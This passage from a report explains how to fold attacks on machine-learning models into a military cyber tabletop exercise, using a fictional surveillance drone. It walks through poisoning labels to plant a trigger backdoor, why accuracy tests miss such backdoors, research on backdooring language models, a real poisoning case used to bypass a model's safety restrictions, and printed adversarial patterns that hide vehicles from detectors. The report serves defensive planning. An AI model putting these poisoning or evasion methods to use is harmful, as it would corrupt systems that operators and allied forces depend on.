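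The control team can avoid this without investigating every supplier. The rules for USSS-A already let the attackers manipulate the supply chain for hardware and software, and the team could rule that training data and pretrained networks count as supplies. It could also begin some attacks with an assumption, such as "the enemy has altered 500 of the public images", and have the participants discuss only what happens afterwards. They would learn how the alteration affects the mission but little about how likely it is, so its likelihood would go on the list for further study.

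The control team also has to decide whether the exercise rules allow the scene. The USSS-A attackers may carry out "offensive cyber operations" but may not use jamming or physical attacks on the unit. Covering a launcher with a patterned sheet is neither jamming nor a physical attack, and some participants will object that it isn't a cyber operation either. Settling this before the exercise is better than spending one of the 20-minute discussions on it.

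### Catalogues of possible attacks

Once the opposing team knows the system, it needs ideas for attacks. The Department of War expects the team's members to know several public lists of software weaknesses and common attack patterns. The department is also developing a library of attacks from past exercises, the Ontology for Attacks in Cyber Risk Assessments, so that programs with similar components can reuse them. The library is at an early stage and runs on the department's Secret network. Each entry must name a tactic and a technique from version 11.3 of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of conventional cyberattacks whose version 11 dates from 2022.

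ATT&CK works well for describing an intrusion into the training computers, which resembles any other intrusion, but poorly for describing what the intruder does next. A team could file poisoned images under the manipulation of stored data, but a reader of ATT&CK would not learn that the damage appears only after training. Covering a launcher with a patterned sheet has no obvious place in ATT&CK.

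MITRE ATLAS has the same structure but covers attacks on AI systems. It includes techniques for poisoning training data, evading a model and copying a model through its answers. It also lists access to the physical environment as a way to gain access to a model, so the opposing team can record an access step for the patterned sheet in the tabletop's usual format. Some ATLAS case studies describe researchers' demonstrations instead of real attacks, so a facilitator who insists on techniques that enemies are known to use should check which kind supports each entry. MITRE revises the catalogue often, so the team should note which version it used.

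*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of the model's life at which they occur, and what the attacker knows and controls. It doesn't lay out an attack as a series of steps, so it is less useful for writing a story for the operators than for filling in the assumptions column of the analysis table, where "the enemy can poison the model" is too vague to score. Using the taxonomy, the team would have to specify whether the enemy can change the images, the labels or both, and whether the enemy knows what kind of model the developers are training.

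An opposing team can combine all three. For an attack through the training computers, it could describe the break-in with ATT&CK, the change to the images with ATLAS, and the enemy's knowledge and control with the NIST taxonomy. Programs may adapt the department's templates, so a team can add a column for ATLAS techniques to its analysis table. The shared library would still require an ATT&CK technique for each attack, and another program searching the library by technique might not find attacks that involve machine learning.

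## Data poisoning: attacks made before the mission begins

An enemy who wants to poison the drone's model has to do most of the work before the unit receives its orders to watch Mordor. On the day of the mission, the enemy only needs to show the drone whatever sets off the planted behavior.

### From an altered image to a missed vehicle

The attacker first needs a way to reach the training images, their labels, or a network someone else has already trained. For the drone, that could mean the public image collection, the labeling contractor or the university. The National Academies also warn that an enemy without computer access could use camouflage and deception to corrupt the data a system gathers in the field. The drone's developers took 30,000 images from earlier flights, and anyone who knew the routes could have staged some of what the drone filmed.

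Suppose that a labeler at the contractor works for the enemy. In 500 of the images, the labeler adds a white triangle to the roof of a vehicle and deletes the box around it. (These details are illustrative, like all the figures about the drone.)

The altered images then have to pass the developers' checks. If the developers inspect 2,000 of the 100,000 images at random, they will see about 10 altered ones. If honest labelers miss a vehicle in 2 percent of images, the same sample will also contain about 40 ordinary mistakes. The developers will probably mistake the 10 altered images for ordinary errors unless someone notices the triangles.

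During training, the penalty that the software tries to reduce now has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{\text{altered}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i'\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_i'$ is an image with a triangle and $y_i'$ is its label with the box missing. The second sum grows whenever the model draws a box around a marked vehicle, because the label has no box there. Ignoring all vehicles would keep the second sum low but make the first sum, over the 99,500 clean images, much larger. The model can keep both sums low by drawing boxes around vehicles except those marked with a triangle. Without the triangle, the 500 missing boxes would only contradict the other labels and make the model slightly worse at finding vehicles.

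The developers test the model, find that it works, sign it and send it to the unit. Months later, someone paints a white triangle on the roof of a launcher and drives it into the camp.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Some poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on all kinds of input. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this sabotage and consider it relatively easy to detect because it shows up in ordinary performance tests. An enemy who scrambled the labels in the drone's training data until recall fell from 95 to 80 percent would delay the program, but testers would probably reject the model before it flew.

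A backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost intact. Banerjee and Aarne mention that one could make military systems avoid engaging targets with a particular visual marker. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses the term "cloaking" for backdoors that make objects disappear from a detector's results.

The effect on a test depends on how many of the test vehicles have the mark. If $p$ is their share, then

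$$\text{recall} = (1-p)\,R_{\text{unmarked}} + p\,R_{\text{marked}}$$

where $R_{\text{unmarked}}$ and $R_{\text{marked}}$ are the model's recall on the two kinds of vehicle. If no test vehicle has a triangle, $p$ is zero and the backdoor has no effect on the result. Suppose instead that 5 of the 1,000 test vehicles have one, and that the model finds 95 percent of unmarked vehicles but only 10 percent of marked ones. Overall recall is then 94.6 percent instead of 95 percent. Two clean test sets of this size could easily differ by as much.

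Even this small drop appears only if the test labels are correct. If the developers drew their 1,000 test vehicles from the same collection, the labeler may have deleted those five boxes too. A model with the backdoor would then match the false labels, while the test would count a healthy model's five correct detections as false. To avoid rewarding the backdoor, a program needs test images that different people collected and labeled.

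Even separate test images won't reveal a backdoor unless they contain its trigger, and the testers don't know what the trigger is. It could be a triangle, a color, a piece of cargo or a combination. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, which a developer is less likely to set off by accident. The National Academies conclude that nobody can test every possible trigger, and they put more emphasis on keeping attackers away from the data.

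### What researchers have achieved

Backdoors in image models go back to *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues. The attacker stamps a small trigger, such as a colored patch, on some training images and relabels them as a chosen class (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, *BadDet+*, 2026).

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues examined whether an outsider could get such examples into a real dataset. They argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That would be about 0.27 percent of a typical dataset for training language models. Strangers can't edit a closed military dataset as they can Wikipedia, but the drone's dataset is only partly closed, because 60,000 of its 100,000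 images are public.

Souly and colleagues then examined how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Across 72 models, 250 documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text. The researchers also adapted finished models with small, specialized datasets. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

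This result undermines the assumption that a large dataset dilutes poison until it is harmless. But producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the safety training developers usually add. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

At least one data poisoning attack has happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. A facilitator who allows only techniques that attackers are known to use could accept this case as an example of the access step, though it involved text rather than images.

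### Object detectors are harder to poison reliably

Experiments on object detectors, the kind of model the drone uses, have had more mixed results. The labeler's 500 images may therefore not be enough, even though a few hundred examples were enough for other models.

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organization TNO tried to poison detectors of military vehicles. They gathered 1,456 online images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, put a patch on 20 to 40 percent of the training images, and labeled the objects in those images as military trucks. Their most successful attack poisoned 40 percent of the training images and made a detector mistake 52 percent of the patched test samples for trucks. But the detector's score on clean images, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94 to 72 percent, and the researchers thought developers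 would probably notice the drop. When they poisoned 20 percent of the training images, which they tried with only one of their two detectors, the attack succeeded at most 10 percent of the time.

The detectors also mislabeled many clean images as trucks, often at a similar or higher rate. Much of the apparent success may therefore have come from general damage to the detectors rather than a backdoor.

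The Dutch team did not vary the amount of clean data, so their results don't show whether poisoning a larger collection would take the same share of images or only the same number. Forty percent of the drone's 100,000 images would be 40,000, far more than a single labeler could alter unnoticed. But the team's dataset was so small that they poisoned fewer than 600 images. If the number matters more than the share, as with language models, their experiment gives a large program little reassurance.

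Dunnett and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the attack on the drone, because they tried to make detectors miss objects. They placed a blue square on some of the traffic signs in a set of street photographs, removed the boxes around those signs, and trained four well-known detectors on the altered set. They then tested the detectors on new photographs with squares added by computer, and on photographs of signs with real squares on them. They also tried a stronger attack, in which the attacker controls the training and adds a penalty for recognizing marked signs. The table gives the share of marked signs that each detector missed.

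| Detector | Data only: computer-added mark, fixed positions | Data only: computer-added mark, random positions | Data only: real mark | Control of training: real mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59% | 28% | 15% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 4% | 0.5% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 87% | 70% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 17% | 36% | 66% |

The same kind of poisoning hid most of the real marked signs from one detector and almost none from another. An enemy who doesn't know which detector the drone's developers chose would therefore run a considerable risk of failure. Adding more poison didn't solve the problem, because it reduced ordinary accuracy before it made the attack dependable. An attacker who controlled the training got much more consistent results, so a break-in at the drone program's rented training computers may be a greater danger than a dishonest labeler.

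The data-only attacks lowered the detectors' ordinary accuracy scores by 3 to 6 points when the marks had fixed positions. Dunnett and colleagues could measure this because they had also trained the same detectors on clean data. A program whose only model came from poisoned data would have no baseline and might attribute a slightly low score to difficult images.

Neither team set out to test aerial images, in which vehicles can be tiny. In the traffic-sign experiment, the mark was a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, and the researchers left out marks smaller than 4 pixels. By that standard, a truck 2.5 meters wide would have to span at least 40 pixels, so each pixel could cover no more than about 6 centimeters of ground. The drone's engineers would need to say whether its camera can achieve that resolution from 10,000 feet above the camp. The attacker could use a larger mark, but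 people would be more likely to notice it.

The drone also sees the launcher from changing angles as it circles. *DETOUR* (2026), which presents another backdoor attack on object detectors, compares earlier attacks partly by whether the trigger works from several viewpoints and in any position. An opposing team should be able to say whether its triangle does.

### Searching for the poison

Developers can search the training images for triggers. Liezenga and colleagues built a program that learns to compress and redraw ordinary photographs. It redraws unfamiliar patches badly, so a large error in one part of an image may indicate a trigger. Given one clean and one patched image from the military-vehicle collection, it rated the patched one more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. The program can learn from public photographs, which helps a military team that has no large collection it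 knows to be clean. However, the test used a conspicuous, colorful patch, and the program might miss a plain triangle that looks like an ordinary vehicle marking.

Other defenses examine the finished model. A detector generates many candidate boxes and discards most of them before giving its answer. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares how often each type of object appears among the candidates with how often it appears in the training labels. A large mismatch suggests a backdoor, and the method needs neither the trigger nor any poisoned images. For attacks that affect a whole scene, it separated clean models from backdoored ones with 97 percent average accuracy, though the researchers set the threshold using the same models, which may inflate the figure.

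In 18 further settings, some involving single objects disappearing, the method gave a backdoored model a higher score than a clean one about 87 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues used datasets with 20 or 80 object types. The drone's model distinguishes only a few types of vehicle, so the method would have less of a pattern to compare. The program would also have to take its reference counts from labels the attacker had already altered.

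### Row M4A1V1

Suppose the program now holds a cyber tabletop on the drone with its model. In this exercise, M4A1V1 no longer refers to the malware on the maintenance laptop. The opposing team files the poisoning attack under mission 4 (deceive) because the ground system receives a normal-looking report that omits the launcher. The analysts leave the scores for later and fill in the rest of the row as follows.

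| Column | Entry for M4A1V1 |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the drone's model ignore the launcher in Sauron's convoy |
| Access | Recruit a labeler at the contractor (M1A1V1) |
| Method | The labeler adds a white triangle to vehicles in 500 images and deletes their boxes; the developers train the model on them; the launcher arrives with a triangle on its roof |
| Assumptions | The contractor returns images as well as labels; nobody compares them with the originals; the program's detector learns this kind of backdoor; the camera can make out the triangle |
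| Time in the mission | Alteration: labeling, ten months earlier. Effect: arrival of the convoy |
| Result for the system | No box and no alert for the marked launcher; normal results for other vehicles |
| Operational impact | The operator may overlook the launcher, and allied forces may get no warning |
| Defenses in place | The operator still receives the full video; the signature on the model does not help |
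| Recommendation | Compare the returned images with the originals; find out how the detector responds to marked vehicles |

Much of this fits the existing method. The Department of War's sample scenario lists outside contractors who handle sensitive components as a possible supply-chain risk. It also lets the opposing team assume an insider or prior access to the drone, the staff or the ground system. Adding a dishonest labeler would be a small change, and participants don't need to know machine learning to discuss how the contractor vets its staff or who can change a finished label. The team can also reuse the access row, since the same labeler could steal images from the drone's earlier flights.

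The pivot is less familiar because the enemy doesn't have to move through a network. The developers themselves carry the altered images into the training computers and then send the resulting model to the unit. The opposing team can still describe this step in detail by naming each data transfer and who approves it, much as it would name ports and protocols in a network attack.

Attackers who control the training did better in the experiments, so the team should also propose a break-in at the training computers as a separate attack, M4A2V1. It has the same effect on the mission, but different defenses would stop it.

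### Starting the timeline at data collection

The sample scenario runs about 25 hours, from preflight planning to final data recovery, so the labeler's work is over before the exercise begins. If the participants just assumed the model was poisoned, they would skip every point at which the program might have caught the attack.

A better solution is to start the timeline when the developers collect their images. The Department of War already allows scenarios that last hours, days or months. The operational team could add the earlier events to the timeline it presents at the start of the exercise, so the group doesn't have to reconstruct them during a 20-minute discussion.

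| Time | Event | Question for the participants |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before | Developers collect the images | Who can add or replace an image? |
| 10 months before | The contractor labels them | Does anyone compare the returned images with the originals? |
| 7 months before | Developers clean the data and train the model | Would they look for a pattern among the missing boxes? |
| 5 months before | Testers measure its accuracy | Did different people collect and label the test images? |
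| 2 months before | Maintainers install it | Does the unit keep an older version? |
| Mission day | The marked launcher arrives | What does the operator see? |

The timeline should also continue after the mission. The unit receives a new model every three months, but the backdoor may come back each time if the developers train on the same images. Dunnett and colleagues found that brief retraining on 50 or 100 clean samples usually failed to remove the backdoors they had planted by controlling the training. Returning to an older model helps only if the developers trained it before the labeler altered the images. The teams normally discuss how long recovery would take. Here it could take months, so the operator would have to finish the mission by searching the video without the model.

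### Bringing in the people who know the data

The Department of War suggests including supply-chain specialists on the operational team, but it doesn't list anyone whose job is to know where the training data came from. An engineer who can explain how the model reaches the drone may not know whether the contractor sends back images or only labels. A notetaker would then record an open question, and the team might not get the answer until weeks after the discussion.

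The control team should therefore invite whoever manages the training data, at least for the opening briefings and the discussion of poisoning. A supervisor from the labeling contractor would be useful too but may lack a Secret clearance. The opposing team's leader could ask the supervisor in an unclassified meeting beforehand how the work normally proceeds, without revealing the attack. The department already wants the control team to have contact details for outside experts before the exercise, in case questions come up later.

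### When would anyone notice?

Operators can usually estimate how quickly they would notice a lost connection or a false engine warning, but nothing alerts them when the model fails to draw a box around the launcher. Even if an operator spots the launcher by eye, the mistake looks ordinary, because an unpoisoned model also misses some vehicles, especially at dusk.

Several misses would be more informative. If a healthy model's mistakes were independent, its 2 percent miss rate in open daylight would make the chance of missing three particular vehicles

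$$0.02^3 = 0.000008$$

or 8 in a million. Mistakes often have a common cause, such as an unusual vehicle shape, so the true chance is higher, but three missed vehicles with the same triangle would still deserve an investigation. Someone would first have to know about all three.

The opposing team can fix the moment of discovery and present two variants, instead of asking the operators when they would notice. In M4A1V1, nobody notices during the 24 hours. In M4A1V2, allied troops report the launcher an hour after it arrives, and the operator then finds it in the video without a box. The operators can explain what they would do in each case. The Department of War already lets analysts record different mission impacts under different assumptions.

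The engineers can help decide which variant is more realistic by explaining what records the unit keeps. If operators log every vehicle they find by eye after the model has missed it, an analyst could eventually link the misses to the triangles. If they don't, the recommendation column should include keeping such a log.

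## Evasion: attacks made through what the sensor sees

Poisoning requires access to a program's data or suppliers months in advance, but evasion can begin after the drone has taken off. The enemy changes what the camera records rather than the model, so even a correctly trained model with a valid signature gives the wrong answer.

### How an attacker finds a misleading image

An enemy can exploit a model's ordinary mistakes, for example by arriving at dusk, but a more deliberate attacker searches for a change to the image that causes a mistake.

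The search is much like training, except that it changes the image instead of the model. In training, the software keeps the images fixed and shifts the parameters so that the penalty for wrong answers falls. The attacker's software keeps the parameters fixed and shifts the image so that the penalty rises:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is the change. $L$ and $f_\theta$ are the penalty and the model, as in training. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker allows. It might contain changes to every pixel that are too small for a person to notice, or any change confined to one small area, called a patch.

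For each pixel, the software calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the penalty. It shifts all the permitted pixels a little in the direction that raises the penalty, runs the new image through the model and repeats the process, often thousands of times.

Small changes can be enough because there are so many of them. Suppose the launcher fills 4,000 pixels, each with three color values, and a barely visible change to one value lowers the model's confidence by 0.00003 (all figures are illustrative). If the attacker changes all 12,000 values in the right direction, the confidence falls by 0.36, from 0.91 to 0.55, which is below the 0.60 threshold, so the launcher's box disappears. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, because about half of them would raise the confidence. Real models don't add up their inputs this simply, but the same reasoning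 helps explain why a calculated change does far more harm than random noise.

An attacker without the model's parameters cannot make this calculation directly, but can work on a surrogate model instead. Another method comes from Zhang and colleagues, whom *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits with the first camouflage pattern designed to hide vehicles from detectors. They trained a separate program to predict how a detector would score a painted vehicle, then searched for the paint with the lowest predicted score.

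### Putting the pattern into the scene

To alter the drone's images directly, an enemy would have to break into its computers. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an intruder with that access could probably do something more destructive. Printing the pattern and putting it in front of the camera is usually more practical.

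Much of the early work used road signs. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black-and-white stickers on stop signs, and the National Academies cite their work as the famous case in which a model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues report that the method succeeded about 63.5 percent of the time at distances of up to 30 feet, and that they got 61 percent when they repeated the test. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition.

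A printed pattern has to work in conditions the attacker cannot control. The camera may record it from an unexpected angle, in shade or through haze, and the printer may not reproduce its colors. Attackers therefore search for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views, with random changes in size, rotation and brightness. This makes the pattern more robust but rules out changes too fine to print, so physical patterns tend to be large and conspicuous.

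Patterns can also make a detector report objects that aren't there. The patches that Hartnett and colleagues designed made a detector draw many false boxes inside them and sometimes miss real vehicles nearby. At Mordor, the enemy could use such patterns as decoys to make the operator waste time on launchers that don't exist.

### Tests from the air

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked a detector that finds cars in aerial images, with full knowledge of its parameters. They photographed a street from a tenth floor, 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters, then used the photographs to search for patterns that would lower the detector's confidence when detecting cars. They printed the patterns either as a sheet for the car's roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 meters, or as three 3.2-meter strips for the ground around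 it, and filmed the same places again. The table shows how much of the detector's normal confidence remained for some of the parked cars.

| Place | Car | Pattern | Light | Confidence remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof sheet | Shade | 20% |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof sheet | Sun | 29% |
| Street, 40 m | White | Ground strips | Sun | 75% |
| Street, 40 m | Gray | Ground strips | Sun | 43% |
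| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Roof sheet | Shade | 21% |
| Car park, 60 m | Gray | Roof sheet | Sun | 51% |
| Car park, 60 m | White | Roof sheet | Sun | 75% |

The same kind of attack cut the detector's confidence by between a quarter and four-fifths. It also worked on moving cars. When two drove past with roof sheets, the detector's confidence in them fell to about a third of normal. The ground strips worked better than the roof sheets when the team added them to photographs by computer, but worse once printed.

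A drop in confidence matters only if the score falls below the system's threshold. If the drone's model normally gives the launcher a confidence score of 0.91, the largest of these reductions would lower it to 0.18 and the smallest to 0.68. At 0.68, the box would stay on the screen and the alert would still sound.

Part of the effect may have little to do with careful design. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, digitally added patterns to aerial photographs and measured the detector's performance with a score that combines precision and recall. A calculated roof pattern lowered the score from 56 to 6 percent, but a random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20 percent. Covering the roof with something unfamiliar therefore accounted for most of the drop. Simulated rain and fog lowered the score to 34 percent without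 any pattern, and the attack still worked in those conditions, with the calculated pattern lowering the score to 7 percent.

Hartnett and colleagues fixed printed patches to a Jeep in the California desert, or laid them along its route, and filmed it from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 meters). The patches had worked well when added to images digitally. But in 22 video sequences, tested with four versions of a detector, the researchers couldn't find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. They concluded that such attacks did not seriously threaten overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time.

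The most likely reason is a mismatch of scale. The team designed one patch on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters of ground, so the patch, 160 pixels wide, represented a square 48 meters wide. They printed it 1.2 meters wide. In a separate computer test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its intended size canceled its effect. Du and colleagues, by contrast, designed their patterns for the same places, heights and print sizes they later tested. Both results make sense if an attacker has to know fairly precisely how the target will look to the camera.

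The enemy at Mordor would have some of this knowledge. It controls the camp, so it can photograph covered vehicles from its own aircraft and try one pattern after another, but it probably doesn't know the resolution of the drone's camera. The drone flies 10,000 feet above the camp, about 50 times as high as the one over the car park. A powerful lens can make up for distance, but the pattern still has to be coarse enough for the camera to record. If each pixel covers 6 centimeters of ground, a 1.2-meter roof sheet is 20 pixels wide and its finer details blur together. A sheet 10 meters long, big enough to cover a launcher, would span about 167 pixels.

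The viewing angle also changes as the drone circles. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes simulated tests of a painted car from all sides and at eight camera elevations, up to 60 degrees above the horizon. Outside simulation, the researchers photographed the pattern only on 1:24 scale models. The drone would be above 60 degrees whenever it was within about 5,800 feet of the launcher horizontally, so even these unusually thorough tests would cover only part of its flight.

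Newer patterns seem to work better as the viewpoint changes, though much of the research is on hiding people. Patterned clothing from *AdvTiles* (2026) defeated a person detector more than 90 percent of the time from most directions, while an earlier design worked from some sides and failed from others. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed clothing to evade detection by drones and reported stable results as the light, viewpoint and wearer's pose changed. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns in a limited set of colors, close to real military camouflage, but the researchers tested them only by computer and explicitly made no claim that they would hide anyone in the field.

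### Using a pattern made for another model

Du and colleagues could calculate their patterns because they had the detector. The enemy at Mordor would probably have to design the sheet using a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the drone's model, an effect researchers call transfer.

Attacks can transfer between models because models that learn the same task from similar images often rely on similar features. If two detectors recognize trucks partly by the roof's straight edges, a pattern that breaks up those edges may defeat both. The drone's developers used a published network and public images, so the enemy's surrogate could have much in common with the real model.

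But a pattern can exploit a quirk that only one model has. Du and colleagues noted that patterns designed for one detector, YOLOv2, work poorly against another, Faster R-CNN, and vice versa. Attackers can reduce this problem by searching for a pattern that fools several models at once, as *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) does for vehicle camouflage.

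Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well published attacks work on commercial products. They reproduced three attacks that hide road signs, prepared each on two public detectors, and tried them on four recent cars from popular brands. Not every car recognizes both stop signs and speed limit signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They drove past the sign three times for each combination, in sunshine and at 5 miles per hour. The car missed the sign every time in two combinations and recognized it every time in the other 28. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced them.

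Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The results in the original papers were a poor guide to which attacks would work. An attack with a reported transfer rate of 18.9 percent defeated that car, while one with a rate of 89.8 percent failed against all four cars. An opposing team therefore shouldn't copy a success rate from a paper into the analysis table as if it applied to the drone.

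### Fooling the model and defeating the system

An attack that fools the model may still not change what the system does. In a 2023 study of automated driving, Wang and colleagues filmed printed stop signs at distances of 4 to 45 meters and measured how often four detectors recognized them. They fed these rates into a simulated self-driving car with software for tracking, planning and braking. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71 percent against its detector. Yet in 10 runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 miles per hour, none of the attacks made the car drive past a stop sign.

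The 71 percent success rate overstates the attack's effect, because the detector also missed ordinary stop signs at every distance beyond 20 meters. Averaged over the same distances as the 71 percent figure, it missed the unaltered sign about 66 percent of the time. An attack's success rate means little without the model's failure rate when there is no attack.

The attacks were also weak at the distances that mattered for braking. One detector still recognized the altered sign 90 percent of the time between 15 and 20 meters, just before a car traveling at 30 miles per hour had to brake. That was enough for the tracking software, which links detections across frames, to register the sign in time. But tracking is not a dependable defense, because the rate of violations rose by around 70 percentage points when Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the whole car, including its braking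 distance.

In the tests of commercial cars, a sign that was visible for only a second stayed in the memory of three of the four cars for at least a minute, until they had passed the spot. Wang and colleagues explain that to hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognize it, whereas making a false sign appear takes only one success.

The same difference could matter at Mordor. If the ground system keeps a launcher marked after one detection, the patterned sheet has to work in every frame, while a decoy has to work in only one. If each frame counts separately, the operator may see a box flicker and ignore it. The engineers should explain which happens, because the drone records the camp many times in six hours and the answer affects the likelihood score.

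A second kind of sensor could also help, because a pattern that misleads a model through an ordinary camera may not hide an engine's heat from a thermal camera or a vehicle's shape from radar. The experiments described so far tested camera-based detectors, so they did not measure this protection. The fictional drone lacks it because it has only one camera.

The operator still receives the full video but is now the only person watching it. A brightly patterned sheet might remove the box but also attract the attention of anyone looking at the screen. Some researchers are trying to avoid this. Yan and colleagues reported that their patterns also made people harder for human observers to find.

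### Row M5A1V1

The opposing team files the patterned sheet under mission 5 (degrade), which covers making sensors and subsystems less effective. The analysts fill in the row as follows, again without scores.

| Column | Entry for M5A1V1 |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the drone's model from marking the launcher in Sauron's convoy |
| Access | None |
| Pivot | None |
| Method | The enemy designs a pattern on a surrogate model, prints it on a sheet and covers the launcher before it comes into view |
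| Assumptions | The pattern transfers to the drone's model; the camera can record it; it works from the drone's angles and despite folds in the sheet |
| Time in the mission | Preparation: weeks earlier. Effect: arrival of the convoy |
| Result for the system | The launcher scores below 0.60, so there is no box and no alert |
| Operational impact | The operator may overlook the launcher, and allied forces may get no warning |
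| Defenses in place | The operator still receives the full video; the signature on the model and the monitoring of the network do not help |
| Recommendation | Film a launcher from the drone's normal height with the patterned sheet, with a plain sheet and uncovered |

The team could write "physical environment" in the access column, as MITRE ATLAS allows, but that would not identify anything the defenders could secure. Stealing the model to make a better surrogate would involve real access, and the team can describe that theft in a separate row.

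Because those columns are empty, participants also lose their usual check on realism. In a network attack, they can ask which port the attacker used and whether it was open. Here they need to ask about the size of the pattern, the drone's angle and height, the light, and what the enemy knows about the model. The Department of War assumes clear skies in its sample scenario but allows programs to add rain or fog, which would let participants discuss the camera and the sheet under worse conditions.

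The department also advises opposing teams to start with the simplest method that would work. An ordinary tarpaulin is simpler than a calculated pattern, so the team should present it as a variant, M5A1V2. The random roof pattern in Woo and Lee's experiment suggests that a tarpaulin might work nearly as well. For both variants, the operators can explain how often they see covered trucks in the area and what they do about them.

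### Is a patterned sheet a cyberattack?

Some participants may want to strike this row from the table because covering a truck happens in a field, not in cyberspace. The glossary of the Department of War's guide defines a cyberspace attack as "actions taken in and through cyberspace" that deny or manipulate something there. The sample scenario also rules out electronic warfare, which uses radio waves and other electromagnetic energy against an enemy. Participants could argue that this excludes attacks on cameras, since light is electromagnetic energy.

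There are practical reasons to leave the sheet to the people who plan for camouflage, deception and electronic warfare. They know how vehicles look from the air, while the opposing team is mostly people who break into computers. The exercise has time for perhaps 36 attacks, and the National Academies note that conventional threats to software and networks often outweigh the new ones from AI. The category would also be hard to limit, because if a patterned sheet counts as a cyberattack for misleading a model, parking under a tree might count too.

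Some of the guide's own terms, however, are broad. Its definition of an attack surface includes points in the environment where an attacker can try to cause an effect on a system. Its definition of access includes the means to "otherwise interact with a system", which could describe holding something up to a camera. The effect is in cyberspace, since the ground system receives a false report. The ban on electronic warfare appears in one sample scenario, and the department lets each opposing team decide whether to combine its attacks with other weapons. The National Academies describe altering the environment as a way to attack an AI system without going through the traditional attack surface.

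*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes radio signals that make a model overlook one type of drone while still recognizing most others. The attack worked over the air at various distances. It depended on what the model had learned, whereas jamming drowns out a signal with power. Ordinary noise had almost no effect in these tests. Most planners would still call the attack electronic warfare because it involves a transmission, which shows how poorly the old categories fit.

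The best reason to include the sheet is that it might otherwise go unexamined. Camouflage planners normally think about human observers and may not know that a threshold of 0.60 determines what the operator sees. The tabletop brings together the engineers who know the threshold, the operators who rely on it and people who think like attackers. Ordinary camouflage is also an unreliable guide to what fools a model. In the *AdvTiles* tests, ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect on the detector.

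A sensible compromise is to include an attack if it depends on how the model works and pass it on otherwise. The recommended comparison between a patterned and a plain sheet would help decide this. Hands-on efforts such as DARPA's SABER program, which tests attacks on battlefield AI, could answer this sort of question. If the plain sheet hides the launcher equally well, the problem belongs mainly to the camouflage planners. The control team should then record who has agreed to take it on, since the missing box would harm the mission just as much either way.

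### Instructions hidden in text

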